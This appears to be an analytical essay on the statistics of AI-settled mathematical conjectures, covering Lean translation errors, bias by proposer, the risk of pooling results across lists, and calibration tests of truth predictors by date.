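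A price threshold won't catch every error of this kind. Antti Karttunen pointed out that a disproof of a conjecture about one of the encyclopedia's sequences was wrong because the Lean version confused two other sequences. The appendix lists a $6 disproof for the same sequence. Some proofs are empty too. For $10, a model "proved" a conjecture about the largest number of regions that overlapping pentagrams can form. The Lean version replaced the pentagrams with plain numbers and defined the count so that it could never exceed the conjectured maximum.

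Such errors could noticeably shift the share of true labels. If 20 of the roughly 76 disproofs refuted only a faulty translation, removing them would lower the disproved share of settled conjectures from 50% to 42%. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues' own system settled and found no translation errors, so the problem may be concentrated among the cases that only the later models settled, which nobody has reviewed in full.

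A label can also cover more than one claim. Reed Kelly conjectured in 2006 that half of the terms in a variant of the Fibonacci sequence are even, and that infinitely many neighbouring terms differ by 1. A model showed that the two claims can't both be true. The conjecture as a whole gets the label "false", but either claim could still be true.

### Who proposed the conjecture

The share of true conjectures also varies a great deal between proposers in the 100 listed cases. Peter Bala proposed 17 of them, mostly about remainders on division by powers of primes, and the models proved 16. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed at least 11, and the models proved only 4.

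A predictor given the proposer's name would presumably learn to rate Bala's conjectures as likely true and Sun's as likely false, which could be badly wrong for Sun's open conjectures. Many of his conjectures state that every whole number, perhaps with a few exceptions, can be written in some special way, for example as a sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients. One number can refute such a claim, but proving it may be as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture. Among the listed cases, the models refuted four of these claims and proved none. Two of the four failed only because Sun had added an incomplete list of the numbers with exactly one such representation.

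Two of the four proofs of Sun's conjectures show only that one unproved statement would imply others, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the twin prime conjecture. The other two concern whole-number values and determinants. A predictor based only on who proposed a conjecture would therefore mix claims that a model can either prove or refute with claims that it can realistically only refute. Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, about 180, so this mistake would affect a large part of the list.

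Across all of Adamczewski's experiments, models had settled 160 of the 492 conjectures by late August. If about half of those are true, the share of true conjectures in the full list is between 16% and 84%. This 67-point range is much narrower than OpenAI's 91-point range, but it still includes almost every plausible answer.

### Harder lists

The choice of list affects how many conjectures get labels and which ones. The system that settled 9% of the OEIS conjectures settled only 9 of the 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that those nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. One of the four was resolved by disproving a weaker variant, which also refuted the original. Such a list can include variants and separate parts of the same problem, so a simple count can overstate the number of independent labels.

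Bloom chose his 68 hard conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems and tried to avoid any pair in which solving one would immediately settle the other. The one exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility appears as a separate conjecture. Unless the question is independent of the axioms, exactly one of the three is true, so two of the 68 labels would be "false" simply because the problem was split into three.

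All 68 conjectures on the list were open when it was fixed, so the 17 solutions by late October are a proper follow-up result. Many of them came from OpenAI's release. But 17 outcomes would give only a rough estimate of the share that are true, because chance would typically move it by 11 or 12 points. Depending on how the 51 conjectures that remained open turn out, the share for the whole list could fall anywhere in a 75-point range.

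### Why the rates should not be pooled

The results so far come from populations with little in common.

| Source | Population | Settled | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder | the most-mentioned open problems | 32 of the top 100 in six months | a fifth of AI results in the top 300 are counterexamples |
| Jin and colleagues | named problems in papers that disclose AI use | 510 of 717 records | 65% true |
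| Leech and colleagues | problems that OpenAI chose | 372 of about 4,000, some partly | 21% counterexamples |
| *OEIS Open* | integer-sequence conjectures chosen by an AI model | 147 of 492 at $50 | about half true |
| Willems | Erdős problems, whenever settled | 576 of 1,221 | 71% of true-or-false labels are "true" |

Adding these rows together would count some problems more than once. For example, OpenAI's release includes Erdős problems that Willems also counts. The units also differ, since one row counts records in papers and another counts families of results. Most importantly, a pooled rate would depend on how many cases each source contributed.

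Suppose 80% of the settled conjectures on a famous list are true and 50% of those on an obscure list, both before and after 2026. If the famous list supplied 90% of the earlier labels, 77% of the earlier labels are "true". If it supplies only 30% of the new labels, 59% of the new labels are "true". Long-open conjectures would then seem to be true less often, although the share of true conjectures on each list had not changed.

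Pooling can also hide a real change. According to Willems, the resolved share of the Erdős database rose from 35.5% to 47.2% during his series of snapshots. If the list hadn't grown, about a quarter of the problems resolved by the last snapshot would have been resolved after the first. The overall truth rate of 71% could then come from 75% among older labels and 59% among newer ones, or from 71% in both. Comparing the labels in an early snapshot with those added later would distinguish these cases, provided that rediscovered old proofs were first moved to their correct dates.

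Even a careful comparison within one list would describe only the conjectures that AI could settle. OpenAI mostly used a single prompt, in which it told the model to assume that it should be able to resolve each problem fully, even if the problem was open. Another prompt or model might have led to a different set of settled conjectures. AI systems also started with what mathematicians had left open, and in *OEIS Open* they worked only on statements that someone could express in Lean. Any of these filters could favour true conjectures, though none necessarily does.

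### Testing a truth predictor by date

A better way to test a truth predictor is to train it on conjectures settled before a cutoff date, record its probability for every conjecture still open on that date, and check those probabilities against later results. Khaitan and colleagues also recorded probabilities in advance, but for whether a model would settle each conjecture, not for whether the conjecture is true.

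This test is harder than holding out random settled cases, which come from the same period as the training data. The earlier example had 700 true and 300 false conjectures, with proof and refutation hazards of 0.01 and 0.03 a year. A predictor trained on the cases settled in the first 50 years gives every conjecture a 0.54 probability of being true.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
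| Settled by age 50 (training) | 275 | 233 | 54% |
| Settled from age 50 to 60 (test) | 40 | 17 | 70% |
| Still open at age 60 | 384 | 50 | 89% |

The test by date shows that 0.54 is too low, which a random held-out sample does not show. But the test understates the error, because the conjectures that remain open differ from the training set even more than the test cases do.

A sudden change of method can make the test misleading. Suppose that when the conjectures are 50 years old, a new AI system speeds up refutations fivefold but doesn't speed up proofs. Over the next ten years there are still 40 proofs, but 52 refutations. Only 44% of the test cases are true, so a predicted probability of 0.54 seems too high. But 96% of the conjectures still open at age 60 are true, so lowering the probabilities would make the predictor worse on the open conjectures people would use it for.

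The builder should therefore report calibration separately for different methods and logical forms, and for different levels of spending if someone has logged the attempts. A list such as *OEIS Open* suits this because it includes failed attempts and gives every conjecture the same budget. If a predictor's probabilities were too low for conjectures settled at $5, and too low by a wider margin for those settled at $50, its user would have some reason to expect a similar error for conjectures still open when the budget ran out. If the errors changed direction as cost rose, as the share of disproofs in *OEIS Open* may do, extrapolation would be much riskier.

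Leaked answers are a serious problem for such tests, because a model whose training text included a proof can recall the label. *FrontierMath Erdős* addresses this by comparing dates. All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, and the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had tested by October 29 was in June. For later models, it proposes removing every conjecture settled before the model's cutoff.

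Cutoff dates do not exclude old solutions that the list's maintainers missed, as happened with Erdős problem 1043. The tester should first search the literature and date each label by the earliest valid solution.

The conjecture's page can leak an answer too, since an editor of the encyclopedia has begun to record AI results there. So the tester needs the wording, citations and other features as they stood on the cutoff date, and also has to block internet access. The agents in *FrontierMath Erdős* had no network connection, only an offline collection of papers dated up to 2022.

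*OEIS Open* could already support a small test of this kind. The models it tested have knowledge cutoffs before Tsoukalas and colleagues published their proofs. A tester could ask one of these models for the probability that each of the 492 conjectures is true, without letting it attempt a proof, and compare its answers for the 160 settled conjectures with their labels. With 160 labels, chance would typically move the overall share of true conjectures by about four percentage points, provided that the labels are independent and someone has removed the faulty translations. The tester should also keep the model's probabilities for the 332 conjectures that were still open, to check them against later proofs and refutations.
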